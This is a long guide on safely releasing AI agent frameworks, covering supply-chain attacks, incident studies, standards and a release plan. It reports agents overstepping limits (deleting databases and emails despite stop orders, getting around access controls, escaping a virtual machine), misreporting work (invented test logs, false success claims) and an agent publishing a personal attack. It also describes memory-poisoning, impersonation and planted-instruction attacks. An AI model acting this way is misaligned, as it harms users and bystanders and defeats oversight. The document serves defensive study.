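Earlier in 2026, attackers had compromised another Microsoft package, durabletask, after stealing its PyPI token, a long password that lets software upload new versions. Read and colleagues at the security company Wiz have not linked the two attacks, but the earlier one shows why a small team should avoid permanent tokens. With PyPI's alternative, trusted publishing, the team names one automated workflow in its repository, and PyPI gives that workflow a credential that expires within minutes. The team must also revoke its old tokens, which otherwise keep working.

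Short-lived credentials don't help if malicious code runs inside the publishing workflow. Version 1.26.2 of the poisoned package tried to collect such credentials from GitHub's build system to enter Azure accounts. The team should therefore build and test the package in one job and upload it in another that installs nothing else. If the project has two maintainers, the second can approve each upload. Both should protect their GitHub and PyPI accounts with a physical security key.

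A team can also run a script every few minutes that compares the versions on PyPI with those in its repository and alerts the maintainers if they differ. This check would have flagged version 1.26.1, because the repository had no matching release. The check would not catch an attacker who had also taken over the repository.

The same attack can also reach a small team through the packages it uses. An agent project built on Microsoft's framework could have automatically installed a malicious version if it was set to install the latest release. Listing exact versions and their digital fingerprints prevents this. Waiting a few days before adopting a new version also helps, since the two malicious versions were on PyPI for less than an hour. But waiting is dangerous when the new version fixes a flaw that attackers are already probing. The team can make an exception for releases with a published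 advisory, after checking that the version on PyPI matches one in the project's repository.

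## Accidents after release and how to respond

An agent can do serious harm even when nobody attacks it and everyone involved means well. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) explains that when a text-only system misunderstands a request, it gives a poor answer, whereas an agent can use its user's permissions to delete data or send messages. Such accidents are especially likely when the instructions are vague, the agent sees only part of the situation, or the task has many steps that depend on one another.

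Researchers have collected reports of hundreds of these accidents. The collections start from failures that somebody noticed and do not count tasks that went well, so they show which accidents happen but not how often.

### What users of coding agents report

The most detailed evidence comes from GitHub issues, the public reports users file about problems with a project. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) began with 13 coding models and six agent frameworks. It dropped the frameworks because most of their issues concerned interface bugs, errors on the user's own computer and similar problems rather than model failures. The 13 remaining repositories include Claude Code, so the study does cover agents, but it provides little evidence about frameworks that small teams build around someone else's model.

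From 16,586 issues, three language models picked out 789 that might describe a safety failure, by majority vote. Three people then read these and removed setup errors, feature requests presented as safety concerns, and bugs with no practical effect. They confirmed 547. These were the most common failures:

| Failure | Issues | Share of the 547 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring an explicit instruction or restriction | 221 | 40.4% |
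| Destroying data, code or system files | 134 | 24.5% |
| Getting around access controls | 100 | 18.3% |
| Losing track of earlier instructions or the state of the project | 89 | 16.3% |
| Claiming to have done something without evidence | 86 | 15.7% |
| Producing false evidence, such as an invented test log | 53 | 9.7% |
| Presenting unchecked or unsafe work as sound | 50 | 9.1% |
| Exposing passwords or other secrets | 44 | 8.0% |

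One issue can involve several failures, so the shares add up to more than 100%. More than 65% of the issues arose while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up software, both of which require permission to make changes.

The reviewers rated the severity of 326 issues, or 60%, as high or critical. Data loss occurred in 170 issues and financial loss in 48. One developer asked for cloud infrastructure for a 35-megabyte dataset and six months later received a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30.

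These figures are based on complaints, and people are more likely to report a deleted project than a small mistake they fixed in a minute, so 60% probably overstates how severe a typical accident is. Popular tools with busy issue pages also contribute more reports, and every issue the paper cites as an example comes from Claude Code. Companies often deal with accidents internally and never open a public issue.

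Each issue is also one user's account, usually without a full log. Some rely on the agent's own explanation of the cause, such as one agent's statement that it had "tried to blame the user". A model can falsely admit fault as easily as it can falsely report success.

Al Hasan and Biswas examined 15 issues to see whether the model or the software around it was at fault. They blamed the model for nine and the software for six. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that framework authors could prevent many of these accidents, for example by stopping an agent from leaving its project folder.

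Most of the reports are from 2025, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. Reports of lost context fell from 22 in September 2025 to five in January 2026. But the researchers list 7 January as the date they accessed the issues they cite, so the January figure may cover only a week.

### A registry of agent incidents

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026, drawn from news reports, court records, security advisories and research papers. In 92 of these, nobody had attacked the system, and 87 of the 92 caused real harm. One concerns a coding agent on the Replit platform that reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes and despite repeated instructions to leave everything alone.

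The figure of 92 includes robots and other physical machines. Only 38 of the records describe a generative AI system that took the harmful action itself, and 34 of those caused real harm. Because harmless failures rarely reach the news, we can't infer that nine in ten agent failures do damage. A single record can represent one victim or thousands.

The registry has little information on prevention. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not establish how any safeguard performed. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could have influenced what they collected.

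InjecAgent is a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, each containing a planted instruction, so it doesn't test for accidents that happen without an attacker. A team that uses it also needs to give its agent ordinary tasks under awkward conditions, such as a missing file, a full disk, an expired password or a restart halfway through.

### Two weeks with OpenClaw agents

Shapira and colleagues' trial of six OpenClaw agents offers stronger evidence about individual failures, because the team could compare what an agent reported with what had happened on its machine. Twenty AI researchers volunteered to look for weaknesses. Each agent had email, chat, an unrestricted command line and 20 gigabytes of storage, and some had administrator rights.

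Several failures followed requests that sounded harmless:

- A researcher asked an agent to keep checking a file. It started two background programs that would never stop, then announced that the setup was complete.
- Two agents that were told to reply to each other continued for about an hour and began designing a system for coordinating their work.
- Agents that were asked to remember a conversation created files that grew with every message, without telling their owner.
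- After the agent Ash reset its email to protect a secret, it reported that the secret was gone. The owner could still see the message on the email provider's website.

Other failures required deception. An agent refused to reveal a Social Security number from an email, but disclosed it when the same person asked for the whole email. Another researcher adopted a display name matching an owner's and opened a new private chat. The agent accepted the false identity and deleted its own memory files. These were attacks, but a real owner would lose the same data if the agent made the mistake unprompted.

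The trial cannot show how common such failures are, because the researchers selected eleven cases to describe and did not count every attempt. Some attempts to cause a failure did not work. In one, an agent monitoring files sensibly stopped after about three minutes. The participants were also trying to cause trouble, on a setup that did not follow OpenClaw's security advice. Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to establish that the weaknesses exist, for which one example of each is enough.

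### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Willison notes that the task was labeled "Good first issue", which projects use for work suited to newcomers. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* reports that Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the task was open only to human contributors. The account belonged to an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun, which replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh personally.

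Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) includes data showing that the account was active day and night for 59 hours, with the attack published eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but a person may still have ordered the post.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. They said they had told the agent to fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. When the agent mentioned GitHub comments, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

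The agent's instruction file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down and not to be an asshole. The file contained no instruction to attack anyone. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the lines had appeared.

Nobody has verified the operator's account. In his follow-up post, Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an agent. His estimates seem reasonable, although he was the target and had no access to the agent's logs. If the operator ordered the attack, it was misuse rather than an accident.

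The operator could most easily have prevented the harm by reading posts before they went online. They could also have limited the harm by stopping the agent once it reported complaints, but they left it running for six more days. They had put the agent on an isolated virtual machine, which protected their own data but not Shambaugh, because the agent had permission to publish.

OpenClaw's maintainers could have made the attack less likely by requiring approval before an agent publishes anything under its own account. They could also have stored the instruction file's edit history where the agent could not change it, which would have shown who wrote the combative lines. The model providers could have trained their models to refuse to write personal attacks. But the operator switched between models from several companies, so no provider saw everything the agent was doing.

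### The deleted emails

That same month, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete. In posts quoted by Willison, she said she told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the framework replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a shorter summary to fit the model's limit. Yue said the summary left out her instruction to wait.

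Her screenshot shows the agent running commands to delete old mail while she tries to stop it. Between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent continued, and she ran to the computer to stop it.

Reports of the damage differ. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) says that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* says it deleted hundreds of emails. A note in one of the agent's commands describes moving everything older than 15 February to the trash, except messages on a keep list. The agent therefore probably didn't delete the entire inbox, and Yue may have been able to restore some of the messages from the trash.

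OpenClaw's maintainers were in the best position to prevent this accident. Yue's restriction was only text in the prompt, so compaction could remove it. A framework can store such restrictions separately and add them to the prompt in every round. Better still, its code can require approval before any deletion, which works even if the restriction is missing from the prompt. The framework can also detect a stop message and end all running commands without waiting for the model to respond.

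A small team can test these protections in an afternoon. It can give the agent a restriction, fill the conversation until compaction occurs, and check whether the agent still obeys. It can then send a stop message during a long task and measure how long the agent keeps working.

Yue could have given the agent read-only access, which is enough for suggesting deletions. She called the accident a "rookie mistake", but she is a safety specialist who had tried the agent for weeks, and most operators will be less careful. The model provider had less influence, since a model can't follow an instruction that the framework has stopped sending. The screenshot does not show whether her later stop messages reached the model.

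### What an author can do once copies are everywhere

When an operator reports an accident, the code's author should first ask them to stop the agent, cancel its passwords and keys, and copy the logs and settings before restarting anything. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw, identifies the main difficulty in an investigation as separating what the agent did from what the user requested, knew or intended. An investigator therefore needs the operator's messages, the prompt as the model received it after any compaction, and every command the agent ran.

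The author can often warn other operators the same day, before anyone understands the cause. If outsiders can't trigger the accident, announcing it doesn't help attackers the way announcing a security flaw would. A message such as "turn off the mail tool until further notice" protects people while the team works on a fix and a test that reproduces the accident.

The author should also stop new people from installing the faulty version. On PyPI, the author can "yank" it, which makes installation tools skip it unless someone requests that exact version, in which case the tools can display the author's reason. Yanking is usually better than deleting after an accident, because deletion can break other projects that depend on the version. A package containing malicious code should be deleted. Neither yanking nor deleting removes copies that people have already installed, or forks, which are separate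 copies of the project that other developers maintain. The author can look for the most active forks and open an issue on each.

A framework that checks for security releases at start-up can use the same check to warn operators about accidents. It can download a short list of unsafe versions and, if a problem is severe, turn off the affected tool until the operator updates or overrides the block.

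Some operators will reasonably object to this, because whoever controls the list can interfere with every installation, and whoever runs the server can see from each check that someone is using the software. The author can limit the danger by letting the list turn features off but never on, and by keeping its text out of the model's prompt. Operators should also be able to disable the check.

A public account helps people who use a fork or who read about the accident elsewhere. It should list the affected versions, the known harm and what is still uncertain, and the author should date each correction. If these details are missing, other people may report them wrongly. Ars Technica withdrew an article about the attack on Shambaugh because a reporter had used AI to generate quotations that Shambaugh never said.

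The author can also file the case with an incident database, such as the AI Incident Database, which accepts public submissions and includes events that nearly caused harm. It has grouped several reports, including *Report 6894* (2026), under Incident 1373, the Shambaugh case. The OECD runs a monitor that finds incidents through news coverage, but its entries can contain very little detail. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) consists mainly of a few AI-generated sentences that don't mention compaction, the model or the version of OpenClaw. A report from the software's author could supply these details.

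### Why many accidents go unrecorded

Some operators never notice that anything went wrong. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that a failing agent often looks healthy while it produces plausible but wrong results. The developer with the unnecessary cloud database found out only because a bill arrived. Others notice but think they made a beginner's mistake, so they have little reason to report a fault in the software. Companies may stay quiet to protect their reputation, and they settle many disputes out of court.

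*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that the OECD and the EU AI Act define incidents mainly by harm that has occurred, so if an operator stops an agent a second before it deletes a database, the event may not count. Other high-risk industries collect such near misses to find dangers early, but no widely adopted system does this for AI.

People without technical knowledge may struggle to describe what happened, or to tell whether the framework, the model or a skill caused it. But automatic monitoring cannot replace their reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those services had professional monitoring, whereas a small team normally cannot see its users' machines.

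A framework can make reporting easier with a command that collects the version, settings and recent actions into a draft report. The draft should stay on the operator's computer until they have checked it for passwords and private messages and chosen to send it. The team can say in the README that it wants to hear about near misses and accidents that operators consider their own fault.

### A one-page incident report

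No reporting standard exists for security incidents involving agents, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which draws on the views of 23 experts. A full description of an incident could include the agent's memory, its connections to other agents, the version of every tool and all the messages exchanged. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) found in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that existing databases lack activity logs, details of the system and information about its tools.

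A small team can put the main facts on one page and keep the logs separately. The table below fills in such a page for the email case, using only Yue's quoted posts and screenshot.

| Field | What to write | The email case |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | What happened, in two sentences | The agent deleted emails after its operator had told it to wait |
| Times | When it began, when someone noticed and when it stopped, marked as exact or estimated | Noticed by 6:00 p.m. and still running at 6:03 |
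| Harm | Who lost what, and whether they recovered it | Old emails. Number and recovery unknown |
| Software | Versions of the framework, model and skills, and the type of computer | OpenClaw on a Mac mini. Versions and model unknown |
| Permissions | What the agent could reach, and whether approval and the sandbox were on | Could run commands and delete mail. Settings unknown |
| Instructions | The exact request and any restrictions | Suggest what to archive or delete, and take no action until told |
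| Actions | Commands and messages in order, with times | Partly visible in the screenshot |
| Safeguards | What worked, what failed and what was off | Messages from a phone did not stop the agent |
| Likely cause | The best explanation, who proposed it and how certain they are | Compaction removed the instruction, according to Yue |
| Response | Temporary precautions, affected versions and the fix | Unknown |
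| Evidence and contact | Where the logs are and who can answer questions | Screenshot only |

A maintainer would need the unknown entries most. Without the version and settings, outsiders cannot reproduce the accident or check whether a later release prevents it.

The incident report should keep recorded actions separate from anyone's explanation of them, including the agent's. The author should remove passwords and the names of bystanders, and ask the operator before publishing private messages. A first version can appear within a few days with several fields marked "unknown", as long as someone on the team is assigned to fill them in.

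## Standards light enough for a small team

Containers, approval prompts, safety tests, warnings and incident reports are more work than a few researchers can do in the week before a release. A voluntary standard can help them decide what to do first. However, the standard that best suits small projects does not cover how agents behave, and most standards for agents are designed for organisations with staff. A team of one to five people therefore has to combine parts of several standards.

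### The OpenSSF Baseline

OpenSSF's *OSPS Baseline checklist* (2026) groups 64 security requirements for open-source projects into three levels. Level 1 is for any project, even one with a single maintainer, according to OpenSSF's *Open Source Project Security Baseline* (2026). Level 2 is for code with at least two maintainers and a few regular users, and Level 3 is for code with many regular users.

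Level 1 has 24 requirements, such as having maintainers sign in with a second factor, keeping passwords out of the repository and naming a security contact. A new public GitHub repository with an MIT licence probably meets about half of them, because GitHub provides encrypted connections, a public change history and a place for discussion.

Level 2 adds 19 requirements, including automated tests, a security assessment and a private way to report flaws. An author working alone should set up private reporting anyway. Level 3 adds 21 more, including approval of each change by someone other than its author, which a sole maintainer cannot arrange.

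Level 1 also requires a licence that meets the usual definitions of open or free software. A team that forbids harmful uses through a Responsible AI Licence therefore fails the lowest level, even if its code is secure.

None of the 64 requirements limits what an agent may do. At Level 1, a project's automated build system must clean up text from strangers, such as the titles of proposed changes, before using it. This stops a title from running as a command, but a coding agent that reads the title may still follow an instruction in it. The requirement closest to an agent card, at Level 2, is that the design documents show "all actions and actors within the system". A team could list the model and its tools in those documents.

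Maintainers mostly assess their own projects. Wheeler (2026) explains in *Getting an OpenSSF Baseline Badge with the Best Practices Badge System* that OpenSSF's older badge programme now covers the three Baseline levels. Maintainers fill in an online form stating which practices their project follows, with links to evidence, and can then display a badge. According to Better Scientific Software's *OpenSSF Best Practices Badge Program*, only 1,019 of the programme's 5,735 registered projects had reached the "passing" level in May 2023.

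OpenSSF's *12930 Projects* shows how much the programme has grown since then. It includes vellaveto, a tool that controls which actions agents may take, at 91% of the passing level. OpenSSF's *11447 Projects* includes a program that connects AI assistants to Snowflake databases. That program is registered under one person's name and stands at 178%, so it has passed and is well on the way to the next level. Some small agent projects therefore use the badge, though these two are add-ons for agents rather than complete frameworks.

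### OWASP's list of agent risks

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. OWASP (2025) says more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners contributed to the list. The ten risks are hijacked goals, misused tools, abused identities and permissions, compromised components, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, people's misplaced trust in agents, and rogue agents.

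A small team can go through the list in an afternoon, asking whether each risk could affect the agent and what would stop it. If the agent keeps nothing between tasks, the team can skip most of the work on memory. For each remaining risk, the team can write down the protection and a test that would show the protection failing.

The list has no pass mark, and nobody certifies that a project has dealt with the ten risks. It also contains little information about how often each risk causes harm. A supporter from a security company noted in OWASP's *Top 10 Risks and Mitigations for Agentic AI Security* (2025) that agents in real use were still at an early stage, so the selection probably rests more on expert judgement than on incident counts. It is hard to know how many small teams use the list, because they can do so without telling anyone.

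### Agent standards at NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has several projects on agents but has not finished a standard that a small team could adopt. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, launched in February 2026, covers voluntary guidelines, shared protocols and research on how agents prove their identity.

The most concrete plan builds on SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls. An "overlay" selects and adapts those controls for one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists planned overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. (US agencies have had to call AI "Super Intelligence" since September 2026.) By late October, more than a year after the concept paper, the project page had only an outline for predictive AI and no draft for agents.

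In November NIST released *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a draft classification of attacks on agents, with comments open until 18 December. Small teams can use the comment period to point out where the draft does not fit their work, and they have reason to, because people who write agent frameworks are easy to overlook. For example, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) proposes clarifying the responsibilities of "model developers, deployers, and users", which leaves out anyone who writes only the framework.

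The most usable American document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with two security agencies, NSA and CISA. Its ten practices are for organisations that train or test very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Some of the advice takes a small team little effort, such as giving an agent only the access it needs, limiting network access to an allowlist and building a way to stop the agent quickly. Other parts, such as regular drills and partnerships with outside auditors, assume a larger organisation.

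The document also defines a near miss, an event that caused no incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A small team can use this definition in its own records, but it should be more careful with the definition of an incident, which covers only actions that nobody instructed the agent to take. The agencies treat a file deletion caused by a prompt injection as instructed. The operator still loses the files, so a small team should record harmful actions whether or not they count as instructed.

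### Singapore's framework and the OpenClaw case study

The most detailed advice on agents is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). It is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It covers limiting risks in advance, keeping people accountable, technical controls, and users' responsibilities. The framework is voluntary, and nobody certifies compliance.

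The framework separates what an agent can do from how much it decides for itself. An agent that only reads a database can plan its own work with little danger, while an agent that can make payments may need approval even when it follows a fixed procedure. A small team can often make its agent safer by removing a tool, without adding any supervision.

IMDA revised the framework in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies. Most of its case studies come from companies and public bodies, including a bank and an accounting firm. The case study on OpenClaw is the most relevant to small teams. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) draws on the experience of Singapore's government technology and cybersecurity agencies and of companies such as Grab, Microsoft and Tencent.

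The case study reports that a public database listed more than 400 CVEs for OpenClaw in late April, over 100 of them high severity and more than ten critical. Many of the project's advisories had lacked CVE numbers in March, so the backlog had evidently shrunk.

IMDA also explains how an attacker can spread an attack over time through an agent's memory. The attacker first plants an instruction to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing a financial report, and later plants another to copy any such collection to an outside backup. Each instruction looks reasonable alone, but together they make the agent send the company's data to a stranger the next time somebody asks for a report. A filter that examines one message at a time could easily miss this.

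The case study recommends that operators:

- run OpenClaw on a separate device or cloud machine, without administrator rights;
- use several agents with narrow jobs instead of one that can do everything;
- enforce approval in software instead of relying on written instructions;
- keep the stop switch, network rules and logs where the agent cannot change them;
- try forbidden actions on purpose, to confirm that the limits work;
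- rebuild the agent's environment from a clean copy after a suspected attack.

IMDA recommends giving the agent a placeholder instead of a real password or key. The agent sends its request with the placeholder to a separate program, which checks the request, swaps in the real key and forwards it to the service. The agent never sees the key, so it cannot leak it into a log or an email, but it can still misuse the service through permitted requests. A small team would have to write this program or borrow one, so the method makes most sense for an agent that handles valuable accounts.

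Some of the advice doesn't suit research agents. IMDA says operators should let OpenClaw retrieve data only from trusted sources, but an agent that searches the scientific literature has to read documents by strangers. Its developers have to assume that some of those documents contain planted instructions, and they have to limit what the agent can do after reading them.

The main weakness for framework authors is that IMDA addresses its advice to operators. For example, it tells them to move OpenClaw's logs out of a temporary folder that the computer clears at each restart. OpenClaw's maintainers could fix this for everyone by changing the default. Another team can read the case study as a list of problems that operators should not have to fix themselves.

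| | What it covers | Who checks | What it leaves out | Use by small projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF's Baseline | Accounts, releases, documentation and handling of flaws | The project itself, with public evidence | The agent's permissions, approvals and behaviour | Some, including tools for agents |
| OWASP's Top 10 | Ten kinds of risk and ways to reduce them | Nobody | A pass mark, and how often each risk causes harm | Unknown |
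| NIST's agent work | Guidelines, protocols, planned controls and incident practices | Nobody | A finished set of controls for agents | Little to adopt yet |
| IMDA's framework | Permissions, human approval, testing and monitoring | Nobody | Advice for authors who cannot see their operators | Its examples come mostly from larger organisations |

### Checklists for academic releases

Many computer science conferences already check code before publication. Volunteers called artifact reviewers download the software behind an accepted paper and try to run it. The Association for Computing Machinery awards badges to papers whose code is available, works and reproduces the results. These badges offer little information about safety, because an agent can pass all these checks and still delete files it shouldn't touch.

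USENIX Security's template for describing an artifact has a section on risks to the reviewers' own machines and data. Reviewers are in much the same position as the first operators, so authors could reuse most of what they write there in the README. NeurIPS could extend its safeguards question, which covers only data and models, to code that acts without a person approving each step. Authors would need a few lines to list what the agent can change, which limits are on by default and what happened in tests with planted instructions.

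Code-hosting sites could add a label showing whether an agent runs commands without approval by default, much as GitHub already shows whether a repository has a licence and a security policy. The site would normally have to rely on the maintainers' word, and a single change to the code could make the label wrong. Setting the label with an automatic test at each release would be more reliable. An operator who adapts the code could still copy the label along with it, as happened with the warnings on HumanEval.

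### Objections to standards for volunteers

Many volunteers have no time for compliance work. In *What any project can learn from the Open Source Project Security Baseline*, trumant suspects that many of the companies that backed OpenSSF do not meet every requirement in their own projects. That is plausible, and it would be unreasonable to expect more of a doctoral student than of those companies. Even a measure that is quick to adopt can create work later. A private reporting channel, for example, needs somebody to answer the reports, as the maintainer of rclone found.

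The objection is much stronger against Level 3 than against Level 1, which a small team can probably finish in a day or two. Projects can also do the work together. The Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Notes Quarter of Growth* reports that dozens of projects reached the Baseline during the Security Slam 2026 event and published their first formal analyses of how someone might attack them. The announcement doesn't give the hours this took or the number of small projects involved.

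Critics also say that badges reward paperwork. At Levels 2 and 3 of the Baseline, 20 of the 40 requirements concern what the project's documentation must contain, compared with four of 24 at Level 1. A project could meet all 64 and still release an agent that deletes email without asking. Some of the paperwork is useful, since people who find a flaw need to know where to report it. But a small team should first work on protections it can test, because a test fails if a later change removes the protection, while a policy document stays the same.

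A third complaint is that operators ignore badges and standards, and many probably do, just as web users click past some security warnings. A badge is more useful to a company that is choosing components and has someone to read the evidence. Ordinary operators benefit most from the parts of a standard that change the software's defaults.

Some people argue that the companies that profit from free software should pay to secure it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already assigns some of this work to manufacturers. But a new research agent may have no company supporting it for months, and only the author can choose the defaults for the first release. In a fair division, the author would choose those defaults and provide a basic reporting channel, while companies that build products on the code would pay for audits, long-term support and the second reviewer that Level 3 requires.

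### Paid audits and other help

A small team can sometimes get expert help without paying for it. Patch the Planet, the programme behind the OpenClaw audit, gives selected projects a week of a Trail of Bits engineer's time and gives their maintainers six months of a paid ChatGPT subscription.

Much work remains after the engineers find a flaw. According to the programme's public tracker, they had reported 2,055 issues across 72 codebases and written fixes for 679, about a third. Maintainers had accepted 472 fixes, equal to 23% of the reported issues. Maintainers quoted on the programme's website praise the accuracy of the reports, though Trail of Bits chose the quotations. One maintainer said it would take a while to get through all the findings. A team of three should therefore apply when it has time to review fixes, and ask the engineer to concentrate on the code that controls permissions.

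A new research agent is unlikely to qualify for the programme, and foundation staff tend to arrive late, as OpenClaw's did. The US National Science Foundation funds security work on open-source ecosystems, including agent protocols. This funding may suit a university group once others have started to build on its code. Until then, the group's best source of help is probably its own university, where a security officer or research programmer might spend an afternoon trying to break the agent.

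Borrowing another project's protections can save more time than an audit. *Secure Agents setup* (Potiuk, 2026) describes protections built by the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that hosts volunteer projects. They are for maintainers who use coding agents on confidential material, such as unpublished security reports. A small program starts the agent without the passwords stored in the user's command-line settings. A sandbox limits which files the agent's commands can read, and separate rules cover the agent's built-in file tools, which run outside the sandbox. Any action that other people can see, such as posting a comment on GitHub, needs approval.

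The first version required approval too often. Its broad rule covered reading GitHub pages as well as changing them, so work across 30 issue trackers could produce a hundred prompts. Potiuk writes that "the hundredth gets the attention the first deserved". Apache therefore offers two programs for GitHub actions. One can only read, whatever options the agent gives it, so it runs without approval. The other can make changes, and a person has to confirm each change.

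Apache did not rely on the agent to identify the skill making a request, because the agent could give another skill's name. Potiuk notes that the setup doesn't protect a secret stored inside the project folder, and that its network restrictions still have a gap on Macs.

### A release plan for a three-person group

Suppose a doctoral student, a postdoctoral researcher and a professor want to release an agent that searches for papers, downloads data, writes and runs analysis code, and posts the results on GitHub. They already run it in a container for their own experiments. The hours below are illustrative, not measured, and a group without a container would need more time.

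| Order | Measure | Hours | Failure it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List everything the agent can reach, remove tools it doesn't need, and decide what to publish | 3 | Unnecessary access, or release of a dangerous component | A dated note giving the reasons |
| 2 | Turn on two-factor sign-in, protect the main branch, and search the code's history for keys | 2 | A stolen account or leaked key | Saved settings and a clean scan |
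| 3 | Send every command through one function that refuses to run outside the container | 12 | Damage to the operator's other files | A release test that tries to run a command outside |
| 4 | Add a network allowlist and limits on time, storage and spending | 8 | Leaked data, a full disk or a large bill | A log of blocked attempts |
| 5 | Separate reading from writing, and require approval for posts and deletions | 6 | Harm to other people, and approval by reflex | A test in which the user refuses and nothing changes |
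| 6 | Store the user's restrictions outside the conversation, and build a stop command | 5 | Instructions lost from a long conversation, or an agent that keeps going | A test with a very long conversation, and the measured stopping time |
| 7 | Run 100 ordinary tasks and 60 with planted instructions | 10 | Failures that the group has not noticed | Logs that name the version and model |
| 8 | Write the warning and agent card, then watch five outsiders install the agent | 8 | Operators who misunderstand the danger | Notes from the five trials |
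| 9 | Write SECURITY.md, turn on private reporting and send a practice report | 2 | Flaws that nobody reports, or that become public too early | Replies from two members of the group |
| 10 | Set up short-lived publishing credentials and approval by a second person | 3 | A poisoned package | A record of a practice release |
| 11 | Practise withdrawing a faulty version and warning operators | 3 | A slow response to an accident | A timed record of the exercise |

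The plan takes 62 hours in total, or about a week and a half of full-time work for one person. Measures 2, 9 and 10, which roughly match the Baseline, take seven of those hours. Most of the rest is work on the agent itself, so a group that followed only the Baseline would miss most of the work.

The first measure can reduce the work needed for the later ones. If the group decides that the agent will save its results to a file instead of posting them, the agent no longer needs a GitHub account, and only deletions need approval. The tests come after the protections so that the group tests the version operators will install. If the group later changes the container or the approval code, it has to repeat the tests.

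A group with only three days could do measures 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10, which take 22 hours, and add a short warning that it has not tested for prompt injection. It should also leave out posting tools and any others that affect outsiders until it has built the approval step.

The container reduces harm but cannot guarantee safety. Trail of Bits reports that a version of GPT-5.6 specialised in cybersecurity escaped three times from a virtual machine meant to contain agents, once by finding and combining three unknown flaws. A research agent that uses an ordinary model to analyse data is much less likely to try to escape, but the group should still advise operators to keep the agent off machines with patient records or other sensitive data.

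The group can record the evidence in one file in the repository, with a link for each measure and the date someone last checked it. The professor can then review the release in half an hour, and an outsider can see which measures are missing.

Maintenance will eventually take more time than preparation. Handling reports and updates for an hour a week adds up to 52 hours in the first year, and the student who knows the code best may graduate in the second year. Level 3 of the Baseline requires projects to state how long they will support each release. A university group should do this from the start, although Level 3 is meant for much larger projects. The README can give the date funding ends and name the person who will then hand over the publishing accounts or mark the repository as unmaintained.
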